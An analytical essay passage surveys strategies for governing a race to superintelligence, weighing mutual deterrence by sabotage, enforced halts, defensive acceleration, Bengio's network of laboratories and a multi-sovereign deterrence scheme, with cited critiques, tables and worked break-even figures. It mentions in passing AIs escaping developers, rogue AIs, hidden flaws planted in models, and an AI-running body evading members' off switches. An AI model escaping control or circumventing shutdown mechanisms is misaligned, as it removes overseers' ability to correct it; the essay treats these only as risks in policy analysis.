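An American project close to superintelligence could endanger China whether or not the Americans can control what they build. With control, they may soon have China at their mercy, and without it everyone may be in danger, including the Americans. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China would have reason to stop such a project if it learned of one, as the United States would if China were ahead. Governments could therefore agree that a project was intolerable without agreeing on how likely misalignment is.

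Proponents of mutual deterrence most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from research in which AI assists people. Amodei fears that an autocracy might reach this self-reinforcing loop first. It is also a likely time to lose control, because people would barely be supervising the AIs.

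Rivals could intervene, at least for now. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A rival's success in AI matters more if it brings a strategic monopoly than if it brings only subnuclear dominance, which would leave other states' nuclear deterrents working. Hendrycks concedes that defeating nuclear deterrence is a high bar. If AI can't do it, as Fearon expects, China would have less reason to risk a nuclear war over an American lead, though it would still have reason to fear an American AI accident.

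### From spying to missile strikes

States would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if a rival carried on:

1. They spy on the rival's AI projects.
2. They secretly sabotage those projects, for example by degrading training runs.
3. They openly launch cyberattacks.
4. They physically attack data centres.
5. They threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

This escalation ladder lets a state show that it is serious while giving its rival chances to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists steps China might take against American projects, including harsher ones such as hiring criminals to cut cables and assassinating leading researchers. The most extreme step on the list is detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States.

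Moving up the ladder could easily go wrong. Delaney notes that China apparently can't launch a long-range missile at the United States without Americans thinking it might be nuclear. The fourth rung might therefore look like the start of a nuclear war, even if China only wanted to destroy a data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep deterrence stable. States would tell each other what would provoke an attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for domination. They would also accept inspections. An AI might inspect a rival's code and report only whether the code complied with an agreement, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

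Mutual deterrence leads to unusual advice about security. Aschenbrenner wants American AI companies to keep China out, but Hendrycks thinks it is much more important to stop terrorists and disloyal employees than a superpower. If no foreign spy could enter a data centre, no rival could check it or easily sabotage it.

Deterrence is only one part of the strategy. States would also keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and rogue states, and compete by building chips at home and using AI in their economies and armies. AI development and the rivalry between states would therefore continue under MAIM.

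### The strategies that MAIM is meant to replace

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three alternatives. One, a "hands-off" strategy, would let companies develop AI without mandatory safety tests, sell chips to anyone who can pay and release their best models for anyone to download. They object that this would help terrorists and rival states as well as ordinary customers. This strategy is the easiest of the three to reject, since even someone who distrusts governments might not want terrorists to get expert help with a virus.

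*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary moratorium is unrealistic because it would ban exactly the dangerous capabilities that armies want. Without a way to check compliance, it argues, each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on. This argument is much weaker against a moratorium with inspections and penalties. Hendrycks, one of its authors, and Khoja present deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, because wary states won't accept a halt unless somebody can detect and stop violations.

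MAIM's proponents argue that a monopoly strategy, such as an American Manhattan Project for AI, would fail because China would detect the project and sabotage it. Katzke and Futerman share this objection. Many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, and many others couldn't get a security clearance. Protecting the project against a superpower would also take time and money away from research. But this argument assumes that China could do serious damage. If it couldn't, the project might succeed, and the threat of sabotage would do little to deter it.

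### Who still has a master?

MAIM gives the great powers a good deal of protection from domination. Neither the United States nor China could make itself unstoppable without the other's consent. Russia might have a veto too, despite its weak AI industry, because it could attack other countries' projects. Delaney suggests it may even have more reason than China to do so, since it can't compete in any other way.

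However, a power to sabotage is also a power to interfere, and in the republican tradition what matters is who controls that power. If China alone decided what counted as a dangerous project, American researchers could work only as long as China allowed it. If both states agreed on the limits and on how to check them, an attack on a violator would be more like Bob keeping the keys that Andrea had asked him to keep. Deterrence with inspections and agreed rules is therefore both freer and safer than deterrence in which each side makes threats and guesses.

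Most countries have no such veto. A few great powers would track advanced chips, decide which countries were too dangerous to have many of them, and stop projects they disliked. Brazil or Indonesia might get plenty of chips, but only by staying on good terms with the states that made the rules. Neither could credibly threaten to sabotage an American or Chinese project in return.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same inequality. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to build them. A similar arrangement for AI would extend the inequality beyond weapons, because countries want advanced chips for medicine, science and business as well as for war.

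Smaller states might still prefer two or three dominant powers to one, because rivalry between great powers lets them seek help elsewhere. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union. But nonproliferation works best when the great powers cooperate, and the more they cooperate on chips, the less a smaller country gains by playing one against another.

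MAIM also does nothing directly for people living under autocracies, and for this reason Amodei objects to relying on any balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney similarly object that a stable MAIM regime would lock in the current balance and give up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic.

### Can rivals see what is happening?

A state must know that a dangerous project exists to sabotage it in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that detection is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model that programs well will probably also be good at AI research, even if nobody built it for that. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training, and a foreign government would have to follow all this through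 spies.

Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He worries that a sudden jump in capability could surprise rivals. Companies may also learn to spread training across many locations, which would leave no single site to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, and that without MAIM, states would still spy on each other and panic over bad information. This is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would work, because a threat to attack a project won't deter a state that knows its rivals can't see the project.

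Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Abecassis considers it plausible that one could move too fast for anyone to respond. If so, Hendrycks and Khoja write, inspections would help states enforce earlier limits with wider safety margins. They therefore accept much of Abecassis's proposed remedy, which is to set limits earlier, on things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power.

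Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening to sabotage projects that cross a line, but they need inspections to know when a project has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with ordinary espionage and move to inspections later.

This answer works while security is poor, as they say it is now. MAIM therefore depends on a weakness that any government could try to fix. A defender of the plan, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than MAD, and that states will eventually have to do something about it.

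### Where is the line?

AI research is becoming automated gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. A government or company could therefore use "salami tactics", taking many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Amodei reports that AI already speeds up work on Anthropic's next models, which suggests that the approach to a recursion could be gradual. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that a system with superhuman ability in cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered, "it would depend."

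In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have suggested they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that it isn't clear what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot down jets.

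These examples show that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger, but they are easier cases than AI research. Nobody attacks a power grid by accident, and a fighter pilot usually knows whose airspace he is in. AI companies automate their research every day to save money and beat competitors, so they might cross a rival's red line without intending to. If the threat is ambiguous, they will have little idea of when to stop.

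Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments would keep talking, and that early, mild sabotage would itself serve as a warning. But secret sabotage may look like an accident, and a victim that doesn't recognize it as sabotage won't get the warning. Open sabotage is clearer but more likely to make the victim retaliate.

### Would sabotage work, and for how long?

Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware would be harder to attack if it were of several types and belonged to several organizations. Developers could also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them, though he admits that the sample is small.

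Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting these targets would be slow and expensive, and that money spent on armor and guards can't go to research. A rival could also insert a hidden flaw into a model, or pretend that it had. Delaney thinks this might stop the American military from trusting its own AI.

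Sabotage could probably delay a rival's AI project, but the delay might be too short to deter anybody. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) see a flaw in the incentives, in a passage of *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops in response to a threat or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may as well keep going.

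Suppose, for illustration, that dominance is worth 50 times what the project costs, and that sabotage destroys the project but does no other damage. The project is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above 2%, so sabotage would have to succeed at least 98% of the time to deter the attempt. Now suppose that whenever its sabotage succeeds, the rival also inflicts a punishment that does damage equal to ten times the project's cost. Sabotage would then need to succeed only about 82% of the time.

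Hendrycks and Khoja's reply depends on that extra punishment, although they don't put it this way. They say an aggressive state would have to spend heavily on protection, and if it still refused to negotiate, its rivals could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Those steps presumably include wider conflict. Abecassis had predicted that MAIM would need such threats and warned that they are more likely to lead to escalation than an attack on the project alone, so the reply preserves the deterrent by making it more dangerous.

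MAIM's defenders have a better point when they say it doesn't have to stop superintelligence to be useful. A six-month delay might allow time for negotiations or safety research. It might also lead a state to choose a slower method that its rivals find less frightening. But accepting this defense means expecting less from MAIM, because a delayed bid for dominance could still succeed.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

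Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, everyone can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will probably survive, and its counterattack will probably succeed. Owners don't lose control of their nuclear weapons, and both sides understand all of this in advance. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI sabotage lacks some of these features and may lack the others.

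Hendrycks and Khoja reply that part of this list doesn't apply. MAD threatens revenge after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike by an enemy's AI. It also doesn't matter whether the victim can prove who ruined a training run, since expecting the run to be ruined is enough to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja are right on these points, and Wildeford and Delaney seem to have judged MAIM as if it were a plan for retaliation.

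Under MAD, a leader who was unsure whether an attack was coming could wait, because the country's submarines could still retaliate afterwards, but under MAIM, a leader who waits may lose the chance to act at all. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, and he and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. There, a nuclear superpower acted against a much weaker state that had no nuclear weapons. The comparison is a good guide to how MAIM might apply to middle-sized countries, but a poor one to what would happen if China attacked a data centre in Texas.

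The United States might well treat such an attack as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as evidence that vague deterrence works. If it does, it should also deter China from seriously damaging American data centres, but MAIM depends on China being willing to do so.

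Some proponents of mutual deterrence expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attacks on data centres are already less unthinkable since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran did so during a conflict with the United States, and a peacetime strike on the territory of a nuclear power would be a much bigger step.

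### Who would strike first?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) casts doubt on another part of the plan. It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

A low risk of war suggests that the race may be less explosive than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but also that a state falling behind may not carry out the threat MAIM depends on. The comparison between the two motives is more worrying. MAIM encourages states to prepare ways to disable each other's AI projects so that the weaker side can stop a hegemon, but a leader could use the same tools to keep everyone else from catching up.

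The risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of the study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, puts the odds of an attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. MAIM requires roughly the same beliefs. A government won't risk a war to stop superintelligence unless it thinks superintelligence is decisive, but that belief may also lead it to attack when it should have waited. Clark calls this a trap for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI could become may make war more likely.

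Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that these beliefs will spread anyway, since intelligence agencies in both countries can follow AI research. If so, it is better for leaders to agree on limits before they become frightened. This is one of their stronger replies, but it is a much better argument for early talks and inspections than for threats.

The two approaches give opposite advice on fortifying data centres. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading data centres out, protecting them and building spares, so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and colleagues want the important projects to remain vulnerable. Mazarr sides with Burdette and Demelash, and proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other closely, keep pace with each other and make their societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout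 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient.

The better advice depends mostly on how quickly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances that come earlier in some fields than others and take years to turn into usable power. In that case, nobody gets a sudden chance to rule, and threatening war over data centres would be reckless. But if a recursion can put one state far ahead within a year, a well-protected data centre could also protect a bid for dominance. China would have trouble telling whether an American project was built only to survive an attack or to achieve dominance.

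### A balance with a fuse

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM's prediction will come true, by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. His numbers also imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. That outcome wouldn't always mean war, but it is about two-thirds as likely as MAIM working.

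The break-even formula can show how much danger would be worth accepting. The table uses the original example's numbers for the bid, including its 20% risk of catastrophe, and is based on the assumption that MAIM reduces the chance that a rival dominates from 30% to 5%, since it would block the rival's bid too. In the last column, great-power control over smaller states is also assumed to reduce the value of a world without a hegemon by a tenth.

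| Loss if one's own side dominates (d) | MAIM is better if its catastrophe risk is below | The same, counting control over smaller states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 41% |

Someone who dislikes their own side's hegemony can therefore accept a more dangerous balance. A person who thought MAIM carried a 40% risk of catastrophe, and who ignored smaller states, would support it only if they believed that even a friendly hegemon would destroy at least 19% of the value of a free world. If the two carried equal risks, MAIM would be better than the bid in the second column even for someone who thought their own side's rule would be harmless.

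Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that if a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage anyway, agreed limits and a slower escalation ladder can only help. They are probably right about spying and cyberattacks, which states would use with or without MAIM. They are less convincing about strikes on data centres, because a public promise to attack puts pressure on a government to follow through even when its leaders have doubts.

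Mutual deterrence also does little to stop states from gradually handing decisions over to machines, and they could lose control this way even if none of them sought dominance. States would keep competing to put AI into their economies, weapons and command systems, and no single step would look like a recursion. A rival would have no obvious moment to carry out sabotage, and might be doing the same thing itself.

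In return, MAIM offers a world in which no single government rules all the others. It protects the United States and China from each other for as long as each can find and damage the other's AI projects. People in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia would share the risk of a war between the great powers but have no say in when one was worth starting.

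## What do strategies that halt AI or spread it out accept?

MAIM's supporters would have states attack a rival's data centre, if necessary, to avoid being dominated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed airstrikes two years earlier for a different reason: he thinks that under anything like present conditions, a sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone, whichever country builds it. People who share this fear want governments to halt AI development. Others fear the power needed to enforce a halt, and want to spread AI and the means of defense widely.

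### A price in plain words

Yudkowsky (2023) wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article in Time magazine, in response to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. He argued that six months was not nearly enough, because making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the biggest computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

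Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Other strategists leave their readers to work out what risks they would accept. He later explained on Twitter that laws and treaties rest on force, and that writers who leave this out are hiding the downsides of what they propose.

However, a ranking doesn't show how much nuclear risk is worth accepting, and neither does the break-even formula, because it gives both nuclear war and extinction a value of zero. Suppose instead that a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction, since many people would survive it. An airstrike would then be worthwhile if it added less than two percentage points to the chance of nuclear war for each point it took off the chance of extinction.

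One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum commented on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that the plan makes sense for someone who thinks doom is more than 99% likely, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20%. This is roughly right, but the most important factor is how much a strike would reduce the risk. If somebody else would build the same AI a few years later, a strike might lower the chance of extinction only from 99% to 98%, and even Yudkowsky could then justify only two extra points of nuclear risk. Someone who put the danger at 20% and thought a strike would halve it could accept ten times as much nuclear risk.

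Yudkowsky wants the members to accept the risk that a nuclear-armed outsider retaliates after a conventional strike, but he has also clarified that he doesn't want anyone to use nuclear weapons first. He concedes that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking an outsider would be extraordinary. His precedent is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a forum commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Neither led to a wider war, but another commenter pointed out that both times a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

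In Pettit's terms, countries outside the agreement would be under a power they had no part in controlling. The power would be narrow, since the members would claim only the right to destroy computing clusters. The members would also be bound by the same ban, but they would decide what counted as a dangerous cluster.

### Keeping one's own companies in check

Tegmark's plan needs much less force abroad, at least to begin with. By "tool AI" he means AI that people can control and that helps them with particular goals, such as designing a drug or driving a car. He wants countries to develop it at full speed while holding AGI back:

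1. A government sets binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft.
2. Companies may sell any AI tool that meets the standards.
3. Nobody can yet show that AGI would stay under control, so the standards keep companies from building it.
4. Other governments adopt similar standards, because an uncontrollable AGI would threaten them too.
5. These governments then work together to restrain everyone else.

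Until the last step, each government has power only over its own companies, and in a democracy voters have some control over how it uses that power. This makes tool AI the halting strategy that relies least on some states dominating others.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a government will hold back alone only if it fears losing control much more than it fears losing the race. In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states hold back alone only if loss of control is about nine times as bad as winning is good. Tool AI also doesn't protect people from their own government, since a system that recognizes faces and flags dissidents is a fully controllable tool.

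*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and several colleagues published in 2024, relies more on international institutions. It proposes a ban on superintelligence for about 20 years. To keep companies well away from building it, governments would also ban AIs that substantially improve other AIs, systems that can escape human control, and agents that pursue open-ended goals of their own. Development would resume only after states had built lasting international oversight and researchers had learned how to make advanced AI safe.

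A ban on AIs that improve other AIs looked like a precaution in 2024. By 2026 it would have outlawed ordinary work at the leading companies, whose models already write much of the code for their successors. That makes the ban harder to impose, because governments would have to take away something that companies use every day.

Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is surely true of a country that believes the danger is real. But a government may see its interests differently if it thinks its own engineers can control the AI, or that its rival's engineers are about to try.

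### Who holds the off switch?

MIRI's technical governance team has compared a halt with the alternatives. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four scenarios:

- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere and eventually use them.
- In "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide, much as Aschenbrenner proposes.
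- In "Light-Touch", private companies carry on with little government interference.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", states keep one another's AI in check by threatening to damage it, as under MAIM.

They rate each scenario for four dangers. "Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
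|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments. Both researchers strongly favor a halt, but they rate it the same for lock-in as sabotage or light regulation. The table therefore gives someone who worries mainly about permanent dictatorship little reason to prefer a halt to either of those. The "Low" rating for war depends on the great powers agreeing to the halt. If a coalition had to bomb a nuclear-armed country to enforce it, the risk of war would deserve a higher rating.

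Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed for a worldwide shutdown of AI. They don't ask governments to stop AI immediately, because they see too little political will for that. Once the switch is built, a halt could have up to three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developers. They would then pause dangerous development for months or years while they negotiated the third stage, a long-term moratorium that could last decades or centuries.

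The switch would work mainly through chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, and so few companies make them that inspectors could plausibly keep count. But this gets harder every year, because training a given model takes less and less computing power. If the amount needed falls by two thirds each year, which is roughly the recent trend, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years and less than one chip after ten years. Inspectors would start with a few giant data centres but would eventually have to monitor gaming computers too.

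The alternative is to stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, which MIRI also proposes. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would combine limits on training with legal bans on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Enforcing these bans would require much more than counting chips. Barnett and Scher suggest "privacy preserving monitoring" to check that human experts aren't working on dangerous AI. People living under such rules would want a lot of say in who does the monitoring.

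The draft treaty gives most countries very little say. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council could change the agreement and carry out its own verification, and its members would be the United States and China, "initially and perhaps ultimately". Countries such as Brazil or Indonesia could join the treaty, but the Council could then change the rules without asking them. Needing only two governments to agree would make a deal easier to reach, but it would leave the other members unable to check the Council's power.

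A related draft would be fairer to them. *Article III* of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. A conference of all members would set policy, control the budget and elect the agency's Executive Council. Brazil would have a vote on who held the power, though no veto. But the United States and China have most of the chips, and might refuse to let a majority of other countries decide what they may do with them.

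Barnett and Scher write that "[c]entralized control of compute resources poses a major risk of authoritarian control". They hope that a treaty with the same rules for everyone, which many countries enforce together, would be hard for any one of them to hijack, and they argue that this is safer than a halt the United States imposes after winning the race. Both points are reasonable, but their list of about 400 research questions still includes how to secure the switch against an illegitimate takeover and how to avoid authoritarianism during a long moratorium.

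The break-even formula can be used to estimate how much enforcement someone might accept. In the original example, abstaining was worth 0.656. If a halt reduced the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% and prevented any state from using AI to dominate the others, it would be worth having as long as the enforcers' power and the delay in AI's benefits together destroyed less than 27% of the value of a free world. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely without a halt and 50% likely with one, the limit is about 98%. A person with such beliefs about risk would have to prefer almost any dictator to no halt, though Yudkowsky doesn't ask for a world dictator.

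### Buterin's case for defense

Buterin wants to avoid that bargain. In his November 2023 essay, he complained that plans for saving the world too often give a few people enormous, secretive power and trust them to use it well. He thinks AI makes this more dangerous than it used to be, because AI could watch every village, which even a despot could not do before. Like Amodei and Aschenbrenner, he also worries about forces that never refuse an order. A dictator with a robot army could invade a neighbor within hours of getting angry.

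His alternative is "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, although he says the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. Some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, so he wants researchers, companies and funders to speed up the protective ones. He gives examples in four areas:

- **Physical resilience.** Satellite internet and local supplies of essential goods would help people survive a war or a disaster.
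- **Biology.** Cleaner indoor air, early detection and fast vaccines would make pandemics less deadly, whether natural or artificial.
- **Computer security.** Better hardware and cryptography would protect people without making them depend on a central authority. Someone could prove that they were a citizen, for example, without revealing which citizen.
- **Information.** Tools such as Community Notes, which adds notes to posts on Twitter when people of different political views find them helpful, would help readers to spot falsehoods.

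Buterin expects defensive technology to make people freer as well as safer. He argues that mountains have helped the Swiss stay free, and that good defensive technology could do the same for people on the plains. If vaccines arrive quickly enough, for example, governments have less reason to impose lockdowns. This approach is close to the republican remedy for domination, since it makes people less dependent on a protector.

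Buterin polled people on three online platforms about this trade. He asked whether they would rather let a single group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone. He ran nine polls in all, varying the monopolist between a company, a government and a multinational body. A majority chose the delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven.

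Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". They were certainly unscientific, since each was small and respondents chose whether to take part. Buterin's followers include many cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who tend to distrust central authority more than most people do. The same audiences probably answered several versions of the question, so the nine results are much less informative than nine independent surveys would be.

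The polls also offered respondents a delay that nobody had to enforce, whereas a real one might need inspectors, sanctions or airstrikes. The question didn't mention a rival who would carry on regardless, which is the situation Amodei and Aschenbrenner have in mind. And some respondents may have chosen the delay because they feared losing control of AI, without caring much about monopoly. The polls are decent evidence that Buterin's audience would give up a lot to avoid a monopoly on AI, but they don't measure how much domination people would accept to avoid a war or a Chinese victory.

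Buterin doesn't believe that spreading AI out would be enough by itself. He doubts that many superintelligent AIs would keep one another in check for long, though some people hope for this. His doubt comes partly from his experience with Ethereum, whose developers wanted to prevent any one program from running most of the network. The leading program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked at it. If AIs can improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead before anyone could react. Even if the balance held, he fears that humans would end up as pets.

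His long-term answer is for people to merge with AI, first through tools that keep a human involved at each step, then through brain implants, and perhaps eventually by uploading minds to computers. If superintelligence is only a few years away, these technologies will probably arrive too late. He objects to a halt for everyone except a chosen few, but he raises the possibility of banning the most advanced AI research outright while requiring companies to publish whatever models remain legal.

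### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would distribute power among fewer people. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he accepts that some dangerous research must go ahead. He argues that regulation can't stop every terrorist or careless company, so humanity needs a "Plan B" against rogue AIs, which may mean having defensive AIs that are smarter than the rogue ones.

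He wants laboratories in several democracies to build these defenses. They would be non-profits, funded mostly by governments but not controlled by them. They would share their discoveries with one another and hide the dangerous ones from everyone else, so that an attacker couldn't study the defenses. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organization would coordinate them, perhaps pool their computing power, and work with a body that represents all countries, such as the United Nations.

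Having several laboratories is the main safeguard. If one member stopped being a democracy, the others would still have AI about as strong as its own. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs at least as strong. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, everything would depend on the United States remaining a democracy and making no fatal mistakes.

This does a good deal to prevent domination among the members, but it protects outsiders less. A coalition of democracies would hold the best AI and keep its methods secret, and people elsewhere would have to trust it to obey its own rules. The laboratories would be forbidden to seek dominance but could still do so, and Pettit cares about what they could do. Bengio's link to the United Nations would help only if the representatives of other countries could see enough of the secret work to object to it.

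In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) still names the concentration of power as one of three catastrophic risks, along with loss of control and "destructive chaos from weak actors".

### What if attack is easier?

Both plans rely on defenders keeping up with attackers. Barnett and Scher doubt that they can:

1. If powerful AI spreads, some of it will reach people who want to do enormous harm.
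2. Threats of retaliation won't deter all of them, since some are willing to die.
3. Defenders must therefore be able to stop the attacks themselves, with every kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
4. Some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to build than to defend against.
5. Defense alone will therefore probably fail.

The third premise makes the defenders' task very hard. If there were ten such weapons and defenders had an independent 95% chance of coping with each, they would have only about a 60% chance of coping with all ten.

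Biology is the hardest test for Buterin's strategy. He would like vaccines to be widely available within a month of a pandemic's start. That would be far faster than ever before, but if infections doubled every three days, they would still multiply about a thousandfold in that month. Cleaner air might be more valuable. If it lengthened the doubling time to six days, infections would multiply only 32-fold, and it would work before anybody had noticed the disease. Defense is therefore possible, but much of it has to be in place before the attack, in millions of buildings whose owners currently have little reason to pay for it.

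Barnett and Scher think controls on dangerous supplies would improve the odds. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, could check what customers request, with little burden on ordinary scientists. But these checks work only if every supplier makes them, so somebody would have to enforce them. The greater the advantage attackers have over defenders, the more central control Buterin would have to accept.

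Bengio's plan is less exposed to this problem because his laboratories would keep dangerous methods secret, which should leave fewer attackers. But if attack is easier than defense, several good AIs might not stop one rogue AI of equal strength from releasing a virus. Bengio also says that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe. Until somebody does, a laboratory that tries to build superhuman defenders might create a rogue AI instead.

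### A world body that its members can switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), proposed in 2026, is meant to combine central control with widely shared power. It would put most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few secure sites under an international organization, the only one allowed to do the most powerful AI research. The organization would develop safe AI and let countries use it for approved purposes. Over time it would hand back more of the computing power, under quotas that could reflect population and need.

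Such an organization could obviously become a tyrant, so the plan gives its members several ways to stop it:

- A parliament could dismiss its executive.
- A large minority of members could vote to pause AI development against the organization's wishes.
- A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off chips remotely, whether the organization or a member state was misusing them.
- As a last resort, states with the means to do so could bomb the sites, which would be far from any city for this reason.

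These checks don't depend on the organization's good behavior, which makes them stronger than Bengio's ban on seeking dominance. The remote switch would also give smaller states a power they lack under MAIM. In an organization with 40 members, Brazil and Indonesia would need ten allies to use it.

But the same low threshold that lets a minority stop a dangerous project could also let it threaten to cut off a country's hospitals or banks to win a trade dispute. The plan would need rules on when members may use the switch, and someone to judge whether they had followed them. Only countries with long-range missiles could use the last resort. And an organization that ran the world's most capable AI might find a way around the switches before its members realized they needed to use them.

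MSADS also accepts some risk of war in order to create an organization that would make war less likely. France, Britain and other willing countries would press the great powers to join, partly by warning that they might sabotage or eventually attack AI projects outside the system. MSADS expects the warnings to work before anyone fires a missile, but admits to being unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

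The model for its early governance is the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, a little over two years after France proposed it. That was quick, but the Community's six members were all in western Europe, and none had to give up a technology that it expected to make it the strongest country on Earth.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

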